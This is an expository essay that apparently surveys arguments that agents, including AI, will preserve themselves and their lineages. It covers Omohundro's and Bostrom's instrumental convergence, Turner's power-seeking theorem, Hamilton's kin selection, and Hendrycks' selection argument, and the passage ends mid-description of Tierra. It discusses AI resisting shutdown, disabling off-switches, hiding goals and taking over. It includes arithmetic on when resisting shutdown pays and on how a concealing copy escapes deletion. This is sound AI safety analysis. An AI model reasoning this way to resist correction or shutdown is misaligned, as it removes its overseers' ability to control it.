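# Would any evolved or engineered agent protect itself and its lineage against rivals?

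## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Some writers hold that any agent, whether evolved or engineered, will tend to preserve itself, will protect its copies and descendants, and will oppose rivals that threaten them. An agent here is anything that acts to achieve goals, such as an animal, a person or a sufficiently capable computer program. Its lineage is the agent and its copies and descendants. A rival is an agent whose success reduces what another agent can achieve or how far that agent's lineage can spread. "Self-preservation" refers to behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or replacement, and does not imply feeling.

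People use the claim both to predict how AI will behave and to justify favouring humans over AI. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, uses it to explain why a program that has a task to finish but feels no fear might still resist shutdown. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, argues that the danger from a machine cleverer than people depends largely on whether natural selection shaped it. In the moral argument, if agents in general favour their own lineage, people may seem entitled to favour humans over AI. But people disagree about who belongs to that lineage, and the economist Robin Hanson counts future AI among humanity's descendants. The moral argument also requires a reason to think that a common tendency is permissible, which the prediction does not.

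In steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. An agent has goals, or it has traits that selection has left in place.
2. If the agent continues to exist, its goals are likelier to come about, or its traits to spread.
3. So the agent acts to continue existing.
4. Its copies and descendants carry the same goals or the same traits.
5. Rivals threaten the agent, its copies and its descendants.
6. So the agent protects its lineage against rivals.

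Two separate arguments can support these steps. The argument from usefulness, which Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom worked out for AI, is that an agent will usually achieve more of its goals, whatever they are, if it survives. The argument from selection, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety applies to AI, is that the traits remaining after many generations should be those that their carriers preserved and passed on. The argument from usefulness can apply even to a newly written program, provided it can connect means with ends. Selection requires a population with a history, but the members don't need to reason at all. An objection that defeats one argument may therefore not affect the other.

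Up to step 3, both arguments cover only the agent itself. Getting from there to step 6 requires the unstated premise that the goal or trait is what mattered in step 2, regardless of which agent carries it. Without that premise, a copy is just another agent with similar contents, and it could just as easily be a rival.

### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach a final goal. For a woman who takes blood-pressure tablets so that she can see her grandchildren grow up, taking the tablets is an instrumental goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "instrumental convergence" for the thesis that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental ones. His first example is staying in existence. If an agent's final goal lies some way in the future,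 the agent can act then to bring it about only if it still exists. So, under a fairly wide range of conditions, even an agent that places no final value on its own survival has a reason to survive.

An agent has this reason to protect itself only while its existence helps achieve its goal. Chin gives the example of a chess program whose only aim is to win. It has a reason to stay switched on during the game, but the argument gives it none once the game is over. Chin also warns against reading the argument as a claim that every AI system will protect itself.

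Whether an agent's reason to protect itself extends to its lineage depends on what its final goal is about. Bostrom points out that software can duplicate itself or move to other hardware, so preserving one particular running program need not matter much to it, and continuity of goals becomes a key part of survival. An agent whose final goal is that a certain disease be cured has a reason to protect any copy working on the cure. It would also have a reason to delete itself if that freed computing power for a copy placed to work faster. An agent whose final goal is "that I win" has an indexical goal, which is one that refers to the agent itself. A copy of this agent would have a goal worded the same way, but "I" would refer to the copy instead of the original, so step 4 would still be literally true while step 6 would fail.

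Bostrom thinks that a superintelligent agent with a goal such as calculating digits of pi would often have reason to eliminate threats to itself and its goals. But he adds that among agents of similar power, strategic considerations complicate these reasons in ways nobody yet fully understands. A fight uses up resources, and the agent may lose.

### The conditions for natural selection

The argument from selection assumes much less. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions. Individuals in a population must vary in form, physiology or behaviour. The variants must differ in how well they survive and reproduce. Fitness, the rate at which a thing leaves descendants or copies, must be heritable, so that prolific parents tend to have prolific offspring. As long as all three hold, the population evolves. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance,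 so the argument applies to culture as well as genes, and people can extend it to software.

Even bare molecules can meet the conditions. Lewontin describes experiments by Spiegelman and his colleagues, who put a single molecule of RNA into a mixture of chemical building blocks and a copying enzyme. Copying errors produced variants, and those that were copied faster took over. With a substance that hinders RNA synthesis in the mixture, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the substance, both doubled in 1.0 minute.

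Lewontin deliberately left competition for scarce resources out of the three conditions. His example is two strains of bacteria that divide at different speeds in more broth than either can use. If one strain divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30, and they start out equal in number, then after five hours the fast strain has grown 32,768-fold and the slow one 1,024-fold. The slow strain has shrunk from half the population to about 3 per cent, though neither has taken anything from the other. Selection can therefore happen without hostile rivalry, so Step 5 needs a separate fact about the world, such as a shortage of food, space or computing power.

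It may also be unclear which lineage is protected by selection. Lewontin reports a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* in which abnormal particles inside the cell crowd out the normal ones, so selection among particles favours the abnormal kind. But a mould with only abnormal particles dies, so selection among whole organisms favours the normal kind, and the two pressures balance. Every organism belongs to several nested lineages, and what spreads one can damage another.

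### What selection favours and what an organism wants

Calling the RNA resistant does not imply that it wanted to resist, and the same caution applies to animals. Biologists call a behaviour altruistic when it lowers the actor's expected number of offspring and raises another's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, the actor's intentions, if it has any, are irrelevant. On this account, "selfish genes" is a metaphor, since genes do not literally try to do anything.

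The goal an animal seems to pursue may be a stand-in for what selection favours. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, cites the ethologist Niko Tinbergen's observations of herring gulls. For two or three days after their chicks hatch, gulls accept strange chicks placed among their own, but by the end of the first week they drive strange chicks away. Hamilton suggests that the ability to tell chicks apart develops as neighbours' chicks become more likely to wander in. Until then, "whatever is in my nest" is a good enough guide to "my offspring". Cuckoos exploit small birds that rely on the same guide.

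This weakens the argument from selection. If an organism has a history of selection, we may expect it to behave in ways that kept its lineage going in the environment where it evolved. It does not follow that the organism has its lineage's survival as a goal, or that it would protect its lineage in a new environment.

### Hamilton's rule

Because relatives tend to carry the same genes, a trait can spread by benefiting its bearer's relatives, even if it harms the bearer. This is called kin selection. In *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*, Hamilton (1963) imagines a gene, G, that inclines its bearer to help others to its own detriment, and an alternative, g, that has no effect. G spreads if it is more common among the genes this help adds to the next generation than in the population at large. This condition does not depend on whether the helper itself benefits.

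The condition has a compact form, which the philosopher Jonathan Birch sets out in The Brains Blog's *2. Relatedness and altruism*. Selection favours the genes for a social behaviour if and only if

rb > c

where c is the cost to the actor, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is the relatedness between them. Costs and benefits are in units of reproduction. In the simplest version r is the probability that, at a given place in the genome, the two animals carry copies of one gene from a shared ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/8 for first cousins and 1 for exact clones.

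Suppose an act means an animal raises two fewer offspring, so c = 2, but lets a full sibling raise three more, so b = 3. Then rb = 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is less than 2, and selection works against the act. If the sibling could raise five more, rb would be 2.5 and selection would favour it. If the recipient were instead an exact clone, three more offspring would be enough, because rb = 1 × 3 = 3. For selection to favour the act, b must exceed 2c for a sibling and c for a clone. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, concludes that in his model an animal would give up its life to save more than two brothers, or more than eight first cousins.

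The same arithmetic applies to harming others, including rivals. According to Hamilton, selection favours taking from a sibling if the taker can use at least half of what the sibling loses. It favours taking from a stranger, for whom r is zero, if the taker gains anything at all, and taking from a clone only if the taker gains more than the clone loses. So the theory supports step 6 in a graded form, with more restraint towards close kin and less towards everyone else. It also implies that siblings are sometimes rivals.

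Hamilton derived this for a simplified case, with random mating, slow selection and animals that breed once. Later work also changed the meaning of r. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why with a game played in pairs. Two altruists get 11 units of fitness each and two selfish types get 5 each, while in a mixed pair the selfish one gets 20 and the altruist gets nothing. The selfish type always wins if pairs form at random, but altruists win by 11 to 5 if each type meets only its own. Altruism can spread only if its benefits go to other altruists more often than they would by chance, and shared descent is just the most common way this happens. So it is already an open question in biology whether descent is what makes something a member of one's lineage.

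Clones are the cleanest test of Hamilton's theory, and the results are mixed. Because members of a clone are fully related (r = 1), the theory implies that they should never compete in ways that harm the clone as a whole. The cells of an animal's body mostly fit this prediction, but free-living asexual organisms fit it much less well, since they seem to compete about as hard as sexual ones. Part of Hamilton's explanation is mutation. An organism with a new selfish mutation is related to nobody at that gene, so the mutation gains an immediate advantage even among otherwise identical neighbours. Overall relatedness falls much more slowly. Hamilton calculated that, at a normal mutation rate, the descendants of a bacterium dividing every 20 minutes would take well over a year to become as distantly related as siblings.

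### Animals that die for the line

Evolved agents do not always preserve themselves. In many species of ants, bees, wasps and termites, the workers are sterile, so their personal fitness is zero, and they spend their lives raising the queen's brood. Serious Science's *Philosopher Jonathan Birch on altruism in amoebas, Hamilton's rule* describes some ants that close the nest from the outside at nightfall, which protects the colony from predators, and then die in the cold.

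Hamilton noticed that the genetics of ants, bees and wasps could favour such behaviour. Males develop from unfertilised eggs, so all the sperm of one male is genetically identical, and full sisters have a relatedness of 3/4, against 1/2 between a mother and her daughters. Other things being equal, a female would do better to raise a sister than a daughter. Hamilton himself pointed out that honeybees are a problem for this explanation, because their queens mate with about eight males. By his formula, this lowers the average relatedness among sisters to roughly 0.31, yet the workers still work for the colony. Biologists still disagree about how much this genetic system explains.

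Kin theory isn't needed to explain animals that breed once and die, because they give up their lives for their own offspring. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez (2026), in *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals*, found reports of single breeding in around 5,000 of the million named animal species. In some of these, death follows a fixed programme. Among certain small Australian marsupials, the dasyurids, testosterone at sexual maturity sets off changes in the male that end in immune collapse and internal bleeding. The testosterone also lets him mate for long stretches without eating or sleeping, and by 11.5 months old every male in the population is dead. Males die however often they have mated, so exhaustion is not the direct cause.

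Some animals die after breeding even though their bodies could have lasted longer. Females of some octopus species die within days of their eggs hatching, but *Senemorphism* recounts that females whose optic glands an experimenter removed after breeding returned to normal behaviour and lived longer. *Reproductive Suicide*, a comparison of ageing in worms and Pacific salmon, describes similar gains in other animals after surgery on the organs that direct the decline. Selection has favoured this early death, and Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez find that it tends to evolve where the odds of surviving to breed again are poor anyway, for instance after a dangerous migration. Where only the males die, the likelier cause is competition between males to fertilise the same females.

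Half a per cent is a small share, and most animals do behave as though they meant to live to breed again, because surviving lets them produce more offspring. Hamilton cites a study of moths by Blest that separates survival from reproduction. Once breeding is over, camouflaged moths die quickly, while bad-tasting moths with warning colours live on. A predator that finds a camouflaged moth learns to find its neighbours, which may be relatives, whereas a predator that catches a bad-tasting one learns to leave its neighbours alone.

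The argument from selection therefore does not need step 3. Selection can favor behavior that protects a lineage without protecting the individual, and in some cases the individual protects its lineage by dying.

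## The view that having a goal is enough

The argument from usefulness reaches step 3 without relying on natural selection. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argues that if a chess player's goal is to play good chess, and it plays none while switched off, it should try to stay on. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalls critics who told him that this "only applies to evolved systems". He replies that evolution makes the case of reproduction especially easy to see, but that anything trying to accomplish something, including a committee or a company, has the same reasons. The chess player has a reason to stay on wherever its goal came from, because shutdown would keep it from achieving that goal.

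### From a goal to staying in existence

The original paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), called these tendencies "drives" and said that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his presentation of the paper, Omohundro assumes that an intelligent system tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The goal can be anything, and the system can be built from neural networks or theorem provers. He predicts that a powerful enough chess robot would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. Nobody would have to program in this behavior, because the robot could work out that each step would help it play more chess.

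The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the word "drive" can mislead because it suggests an urge that the agent feels. He compares these goals to filling in a tax return. Most people do it because not doing it would get in the way of many other things they want, but nobody would say that humans have a drive to file taxes.

Bostrom also explains why an agent that did not evolve might still protect itself. An intelligent alien would presumably have evolved, so we could guess that it cares about food, injury and its offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake. It might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself change that goal. But the artificial mind would still have to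 exist to do the counting, and the more intelligent it is, the more likely it is to recognize this.

Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, makes the same point with a thought experiment about a robot told to fetch coffee. In the Future of Life Institute's account, *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, the robot disables its off-switch so that nothing can interfere with the errand, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

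The argument had changed little by 2025. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give it as their main reason to expect AI agents to develop a goal of self-preservation. They add that people might also install such a goal on purpose, because they want AI to replace humanity or want more human-seeming company. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published the same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that people would by default lose control of superhuman AI, and that this would threaten humanity's survival, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Their account of how an AI would change its own goals is the most relevant part of their case here.

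### When avoiding shutdown is worth the cost

How much an agent should do to avoid shutdown depends on what it would lose. Suppose an agent gains one unit of its goal each day for 100 days and nothing afterwards. Before the first day, there is a probability p that its operators will shut it down for good. The agent can remove this risk at a cost of c units, perhaps by spending time on backups that it could have spent on its task. If it does nothing, it can expect 100 × (1 − p) units. If it pays, it gets 100 − c. Paying is therefore rational when

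c < 100p

The agent should sacrifice up to 10 units to avoid a 10 per cent risk, but no more than one unit to avoid a 1 per cent risk. With n days left instead of 100, the condition becomes c < pn. So on the evening of day 90 the agent should sacrifice no more than one unit to avoid a 10 per cent risk, and after day 100 it should sacrifice nothing.

A small daily risk adds up. If there is a 1 per cent chance each morning that the operators shut the agent down before it starts work, its expected total falls from 100 units to about 63, so it should sacrifice up to 37 units to remove the danger. But resisting can also lead to shutdown. Suppose the one-off risk is 10 per cent and avoiding it uses up two units, but with probability d the operators notice the attempt and shut the agent down because of it. The agent then expects 100 × (1 − d) − 2 units if it resists and 90 if it doesn't, so it should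 resist only if d is below 8 per cent.

These calculations assume that the agent maximises its expected total and places no value on having its operators' permission. Even then, the agent acts to continue existing, as step 3 claims, only if it expects to lose more from shutdown than from preventing it. A weak agent under close watch may therefore do better by doing nothing.

The deadline is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use spare resources to keep checking that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check helps less than the one before, but if checking has no downside and the agent has no better use for its resources, even a tiny gain is enough to keep it going. Shutdown would end the checking, so the agent would still have a slight reason to avoid it.

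### How many goals favour shutdown

Some goals give an agent no reason to keep itself running. Omohundro mentions the goal of turning oneself off, which he calls "perverse" and thinks irrelevant to most real systems. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds the goal of using as few resources as possible, which would limit an AI's growth and power. The case for instrumental convergence depends on showing that such goals are rare, and Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a theorem about this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019).

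As a toy example, suppose an agent can end up in any one of four states and will stay there forever. In three of them it keeps running, in a library, a workshop or a garden. The fourth is shutdown. Suppose also that each state's value is drawn independently from the same distribution, such as a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest value, so shutdown is best one time in four. In the other three cases the agent does better by staying on. If shutdown is one of a hundred end states, it is best one time in a hundred. The agent doesn't have to dislike shutdown for this to happen, because shutdown is only one of many possible outcomes.

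Turner and colleagues use a standard model of decision-making, the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, the actions open to the agent in each state, and the probabilities of the states each action can lead to. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy gets more reward. Optimal policies represent highly intelligent agents. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent can enter but never leave.

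The theorem holds without the random draw. Any four different values, such as 9, 5, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest value in six of them, and a state in which the agent keeps running gets it in the other 18.

The proof starts with any deal in which shutdown is best. Swapping shutdown's value with the library's makes the library best. Different deals stay different after the swap, so at least as many deals favour the library as favour shutdown, and those that favour the workshop or the garden add to the majority that favour something other than shutdown. Since the swap works for any reward function, it doesn't matter which distribution the values came from, or whether they came from one at all.

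In its general form, the theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes that the agent can reach. It applies when swapping some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger, and when neither set shares states with the remaining outcomes worth aiming for. Then, for any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging its rewards among the states favour the larger set over the smaller as favour the smaller over the larger.

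Turner and colleagues then apply this to any single state in which an agent could stay for ever, and show that optimal policies tend to end up somewhere else. An agent can leave an ordinary state of this kind but can't leave shutdown, so a policy that ends up elsewhere has to avoid shutdown altogether. They illustrate this with a point in the video game Pac-Man where turning left means death. The player can reach thousands of long-run outcomes by going another way, but only the "game over" screen by going left. So left is the wrong move for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's actual scoring.

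They also measure what an agent gives up by dying. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To calculate it for a given state, they take the best an agent could do from there under each of many reward functions, and average the results. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a terminal state has a power of 1/2, the average value, because the agent can't go anywhere else. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With three places, the power is 3/4.

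The theorem applies only when there are finitely many states and actions, and the agent always knows which state it is in and follows an exactly optimal policy. The agent must also care only about its average reward over an unlimited future, so rewards on the way to its final state don't count. This rules out the agent in the worked example, whose goal ends after 100 days. "Most" means most rearrangements of the rewards, with each counted equally. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify good reward functions rather than picking them blindly. They also note that learned policies are rarely optimal and that agents seldom see everything relevant to a real task, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over.

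According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner and Tadepalli extended the analysis in 2022 to a broad class of decision-makers that needn't be optimal, provided their objective can range over a family of goals. In 2023, Krakovna and Kramar argued that an agent that learns some goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Both results describe tendencies across many possible goals, so they don't establish what a particular agent will do. Turner has also argued that trained policies don't optimise reward. The mathematics therefore supports Bostrom's wording, "a wide range of final goals", better than the claim that any agent will protect itself.

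### Keeping the goal

An agent's survival helps its present goal only if the agent still has that goal later, so the agent also has a reason to preserve the goal. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro imagines someone trying to make the chess robot enjoy checkers as well. The robot would resist, because playing checkers would take time away from chess. Bostrom thinks this reason is in a sense more fundamental than the reason to survive. He suggests that survival seems more fundamental in humans only because it is usually one of our final goals. He restricts the point to final goals, since a sensible agent will change its instrumental goals whenever it learns something relevant.

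A change of goal can be worse for an agent's present goal than shutdown. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books until an arsonist alters it to love burning them. Shutdown would only stop the agent from collecting books, whereas the altered agent destroys them. In the worked example, shutdown at the start would result in 100 fewer units, and a change that made the agent destroy one unit a day for 100 days would result in 200 fewer.

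Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to an AI that can rewrite itself. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to their book, they say that such an AI will fix its flaws, but will use its existing preferences to judge what counts as a flaw. A serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined doesn't necessarily become kinder. An AI that doesn't care about human welfare probably has no desire to start caring about it either.

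In their account, goal preservation is also less straightforward than it is for the chess robot. They expect an AI to have many partly conflicting drives and to give some of them up after reflecting on them. For instance, an AI with something like human curiosity might replace it with a colder calculation of what new information is worth. It could also discard any vaguely humane goals that engineers had managed to instil. An agent with one clear final goal has a reason to keep it, but for an agent with many conflicting drives, the argument predicts only that its present drives will determine how it changes itself, which may include dropping some of those drives.

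Omohundro and Bostrom both allow that even an agent with clear goals might sometimes change them. Following a suggestion by Carl Shulman, Omohundro notes that an agent might deter attackers by giving itself a desire for revenge that they can see. It might also delete part of its goals if storing them took up too much space. An agent facing destruction may prefer an alteration that leaves some of its original goals in place, since achieving some of what it wants is better than achieving nothing. Bostrom gives the human example of a person who decides to have a child, knowing that they will come to love it for its own sake, though they may not like children much now.

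### Lineage as whatever pursues the goal

If survival matters because it keeps someone pursuing the goal, that someone need not be the same agent. Bostrom accepts this for software that can duplicate itself. He imagines populations of programs that swap memories, download skills and redesign their own personalities. It might then make more sense to tell individuals apart by their final values than by their bodies or memories. He calls individuals defined this way "teleological threads", and each thread is a lineage held together by a shared goal.

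The worked example can take this into account. Let k be the number of units that whoever takes over after a shutdown would add each day to the first agent's goal. Shutdown then costs the agent only the difference between its own work and its replacement's, and paying to avoid it is rational when

c < 100p(1 − k)

With a 10 per cent risk of shutdown, the results are as follows.

| What follows the shutdown | k | Most the agent should pay to avoid it |
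|---|---|---|
| Nobody carries on | 0 | 10 units |
| A replacement does half as well | 0.5 | 5 units |
| A replacement does equally well | 1 | nothing |
| A replacement undoes one unit a day | −1 | 20 units |

If k is above 1, because the replacement is better at the job, the agent should welcome shutdown.

The number k plays much the same role as relatedness in Hamilton's rule. Suppose an agent can give up c units of its own output so that another agent produces b more units, each of which counts for k towards the first agent's goal. The first agent should help if kb > c. But k doesn't depend on descent. A company founded by strangers belongs fully to the agent's lineage if it will pursue the same goal equally well. The agent's own offspring doesn't belong if its goals have changed, nor does a copy with an indexical goal, because the copy wants victory for itself.

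Step 4 of the argument therefore has a narrower meaning here than in biology. An agent has a reason to protect its copies and descendants to the extent that they will serve its goal, and it has the same reason to protect anyone else who will.

An agent with copies may still have some reason to protect itself. Omohundro expects agents to make copies of themselves and spread them out, so that losing any one matters less. But he thinks each copy will usually still want to survive, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. If an agent thinks its copy has a 95 per cent chance of staying faithful to the goal, and will contribute nothing otherwise, then k is 0.95 and avoiding a 10 per cent risk of shutdown is still worth half a unit.

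It also matters whether copies can substitute for one another or their work adds up. Researchers need to find a cure only once, so a second copy working on it can make the first unnecessary. If the goal is to play as many games of chess as possible, ten robots can play ten times as many as one. Shutting one down then loses the games it would have played, however many others there are, unless a new copy replaces it.

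### Rivals without hostility

Many agents would have a k of zero, because their success neither advances the first agent's goal nor directly works against it. They can still be rivals if they use things the first agent needs or can shut it down. Bostrom's pi-calculating AI is not hostile to people, but they are a possible threat and are made of matter it could use, and its goal gives it no reason to leave them alone.

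If two programs share a data centre, one calculating digits of pi and the other searching for a cure for a disease, neither can use a processor that the other is using. They would stop competing for processors if there were more than both could use, just as Lewontin's two strains of bacteria don't compete when broth is plentiful. But Bostrom doubts that an advanced AI would ever have enough resources. Even if its goal concerned only one planet, it could use resources from elsewhere to calculate better plans for that planet or build stronger defences around it. And as its technology improved, collecting those resources would take less and less effort.

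Bengio and colleagues are more concerned with the power to shut an AI down. They stress that an AI could come into conflict with people without malice. An AI that wants to be certain of staying on may find it rational to stop depending on people and then make sure that they can't switch it off, and killing them all would be the surest way. If it were still too weak to do this, it would have reason to hide its goals. The researchers also warn that an AI that expects a new version to replace it might act early, even if it weren't certain to succeed. In the worked example, an agent expects zero units if its shutdown is certain and its replacement will do nothing for its goal. A plan with a 5 per cent chance of success is worth five units, so the agent would therefore do better with almost any plan than with none.

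Rivals do not always have a reason to fight. Suppose two agents can each expect 100 units if they leave each other alone. One of them could attack, and would end up with 200 units if it won and nothing if it lost. Attacking raises its expected total only if its chance of winning is above 50 per cent. If trade would raise its peaceful total to 120 units, that chance would have to be above 60 per cent. Omohundro lists trade alongside theft and murder as ways for an agent to get what others have, and proposes that people build AI systems with cooperative goals and surround them with laws and enforcement.

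This part of the argument has no theorem comparable to the one about shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they say nobody yet understands formally when seeking power takes it from others. Bengio and colleagues argue from history and ecology instead. Agreements between human groups tend to last while neither side can be sure of winning, and groups that were much weaker have generally done badly. Native species also often do badly against an invader that lives in the same way and is better at it, and developers are designing AI to do what people do. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect any bargain between people and a self-preserving AI to hold only until the AI can take over.

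## The view that selection makes lineages protect themselves

A careful developer might avoid the problem raised by the argument from usefulness by building only agents that have little reason to resist shutdown, such as those whose goal will be complete by evening or that expect an equally good replacement. But other developers will build other agents, and people will copy some of them more than others. According to the argument from selection, after many rounds of building and copying, the common agents will be those that were good at spreading, whatever their designers intended.

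Dan Hendrycks applied this argument to AI in 2023. He thinks that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because companies and armed forces under competitive pressure will cut back on safety. He also thinks that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, so he expects the most influential AI agents to be selfish. He allows that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition driving this selection.

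### How AI could meet Lewontin's conditions

Hendrycks argues that AI will meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. AI systems will vary because armies, companies and private individuals want different things from them and will adapt them to suit. Later systems will resemble earlier ones because developers can copy a program, modify it or train a new one on its output, and even when they train from scratch they usually reuse earlier designs and data. Finally, people will adopt and imitate some systems more than others, which is what Hendrycks means by differences in fitness.

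His example of selection among programs without goals is the web browser. Microsoft gave Internet Explorer large advantages. Users couldn't remove it, and certain websites required it. But it gained a reputation for being slow and insecure, and people stopped using it. Microsoft then built its next browser, Edge, on the same technology as Google's Chrome. So Chrome's design spread into a competitor's product without any copy of Chrome trying to spread it.

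The number of generations matters more for selection than the number of years. A human generation takes decades, but Hendrycks thinks millions of AI generations could pass within one human lifetime.

Lewontin's conditions imply only that some traits will spread. To show that self-protection would be among them, Hendrycks imagines two AI systems. One is easy to switch off, and the other is so embedded in an organisation's daily work that switching it off would be very inconvenient. The organisation is more likely to switch off the first, which leaves the second to be copied. Similarly, he argues that an AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has every option available to an AI told never to break the law, plus illegal ones it can hide, so it will do better whenever one of those is useful.

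This reasoning assumes that the two systems are otherwise equally attractive. Customers who have been stuck with one supplier's software might pay more for a system they can easily remove, and systems that are easy to switch off would then spread. Hendrycks grants that developers have some economic incentives to make AI safer, but he thinks the desire for performance outweighs them. His evidence is that developers have moved away from programs like Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, whose rules people could inspect. They now prefer systems that learn from data in ways nobody fully understands. Giving up transparency for performance, however, doesn't show that developers favour systems that resist shutdown.

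### Selfishness without intent

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it increases the spread of the agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions care for all cubs equally would not last long, even though no lion is trying to spread its genes.

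This definition of selfishness is very broad. Hendrycks says that when an AI automates a task and leaves someone without a job, this is often selfish behaviour without intent. By that standard, an AI could be selfish while doing exactly what its owner asked and switching off whenever its owner liked. The prediction that AI will become selfish is therefore easier to support than the prediction that it will resist its operators. The second prediction depends on the comparison between systems that are easy to switch off and systems that are hard to switch off.

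Natural selection can also produce cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that humans would benefit from it. If humans and AI systems have zero relatedness (r in Hamilton's rule), selection won't favour helping humans in ways that reduce an AI's own fitness, however much the humans would gain. Hendrycks points out that people are far more closely related to cows than to AI, and that we wouldn't want AI to treat us as we treat cows. AI systems that share a design are much more closely related to one another, so kin selection could lead them to favour each other over humans.

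Hendrycks has a similar objection to reciprocity, in which one agent helps another because it expects help in return. Suppose an AI can give up one unit of its resources to help people who will then do three units' worth of work for it. This exchange is worthwhile until the AI can do the same work itself for half a unit. Hendrycks compares this to how people rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens have little to offer us. AI systems might still find it worthwhile to cooperate with one another.

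AI systems wouldn't necessarily form a united side. Hamilton noted that even clones often compete with one another. Hendrycks thinks unrestrained selection could leave AI systems in perpetual conflict, and he counts this as a reason to think such selection would be bad for them as well. His argument also doesn't rule out protection that people arrange deliberately. He has more hope for carefully designed objectives, something like a conscience inside the AI, and institutions that restrain uncooperative agents.

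### Breeders and ecosystems

A more recent version of the argument centers on how much control people keep. In *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry discuss AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* gives their conditions for evolution as multiplication, heredity, variability and selection. These are close to Lewontin's, except that copying is listed separately.

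Müller and colleagues distinguish two ways such evolution could happen. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which variants reproduce. This already happens on a small scale in systems such as Promptbreeder, which improves the instructions people give to language models by repeatedly varying them and keeping the ones that work best. In an "ecosystem" scenario, variants compete in an open environment where nobody sets the standard of success, and those that persist, take resources or evade restrictions become more common. The researchers say that selfish replication then reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation.

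They also doubt that people can breed AI as safely as they have bred animals. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help a variant escape. Bacteria have evolved antibiotic resistance this way.

Suppose a million unauthorised copies of a program are running. In each round, every program makes five new copies and stops, and defenders delete 90 per cent of the new copies, so the population halves. One of the million is a variant that can hide, and defenders delete only half of its copies. Its line grows by a factor of 2.5 each round. After ten rounds, about 980 ordinary programs are left, and the variant has about 9,500 descendants. If nobody had deleted anything, the variant would still be one in a million.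 Deleting every copy would have removed both kinds, which is why the researchers want human control over AI reproduction to be complete.

The other difference from animal breeding is the trait that people select for. Breeding cows for more milk doesn't make them better at escaping from a farm, but selecting AI for cognitive ability could make it better at deceiving people and avoiding their control. However, an AI wouldn't need to be more intelligent than people to do harm. The rabies virus has no intelligence, but it has evolved to manipulate the behaviour of mammals.

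The Brighter Side of News reports that the researchers think the breeder scenario is less likely to end in catastrophe, and that they note people still provide everything AI systems need to keep running. Boudry argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the outcome turns on which traits selection rewards and who decides which systems get copied. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues answer that even controlled breeding can go wrong. It may also be hard to tell when one scenario has turned into the other. Rana and Singh, in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), find the distinction useful but say that regulators can't apply it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

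### An experiment with self-copying programs

Part of the evidence for the ecosystem scenario comes from experiments in which computer programs evolve. One of the best known is Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built more than thirty years ago. His paper *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes Tierra as a simulated computer in which programs compete for processor time and memory. Ray wrote one 80-instruction program that could only copy itself, and put it into a memory with room for about 60,000 instructions.

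Each program could write only in its own part of the memory, but it could read and run other programs' code. Copying errors changed one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Ray set no standard of success other than surviving the "reaper", a procedure that began deleting programs when the memory was 80 per cent full. It tended to delete the oldest first, though programs that made many errors moved up the queue.

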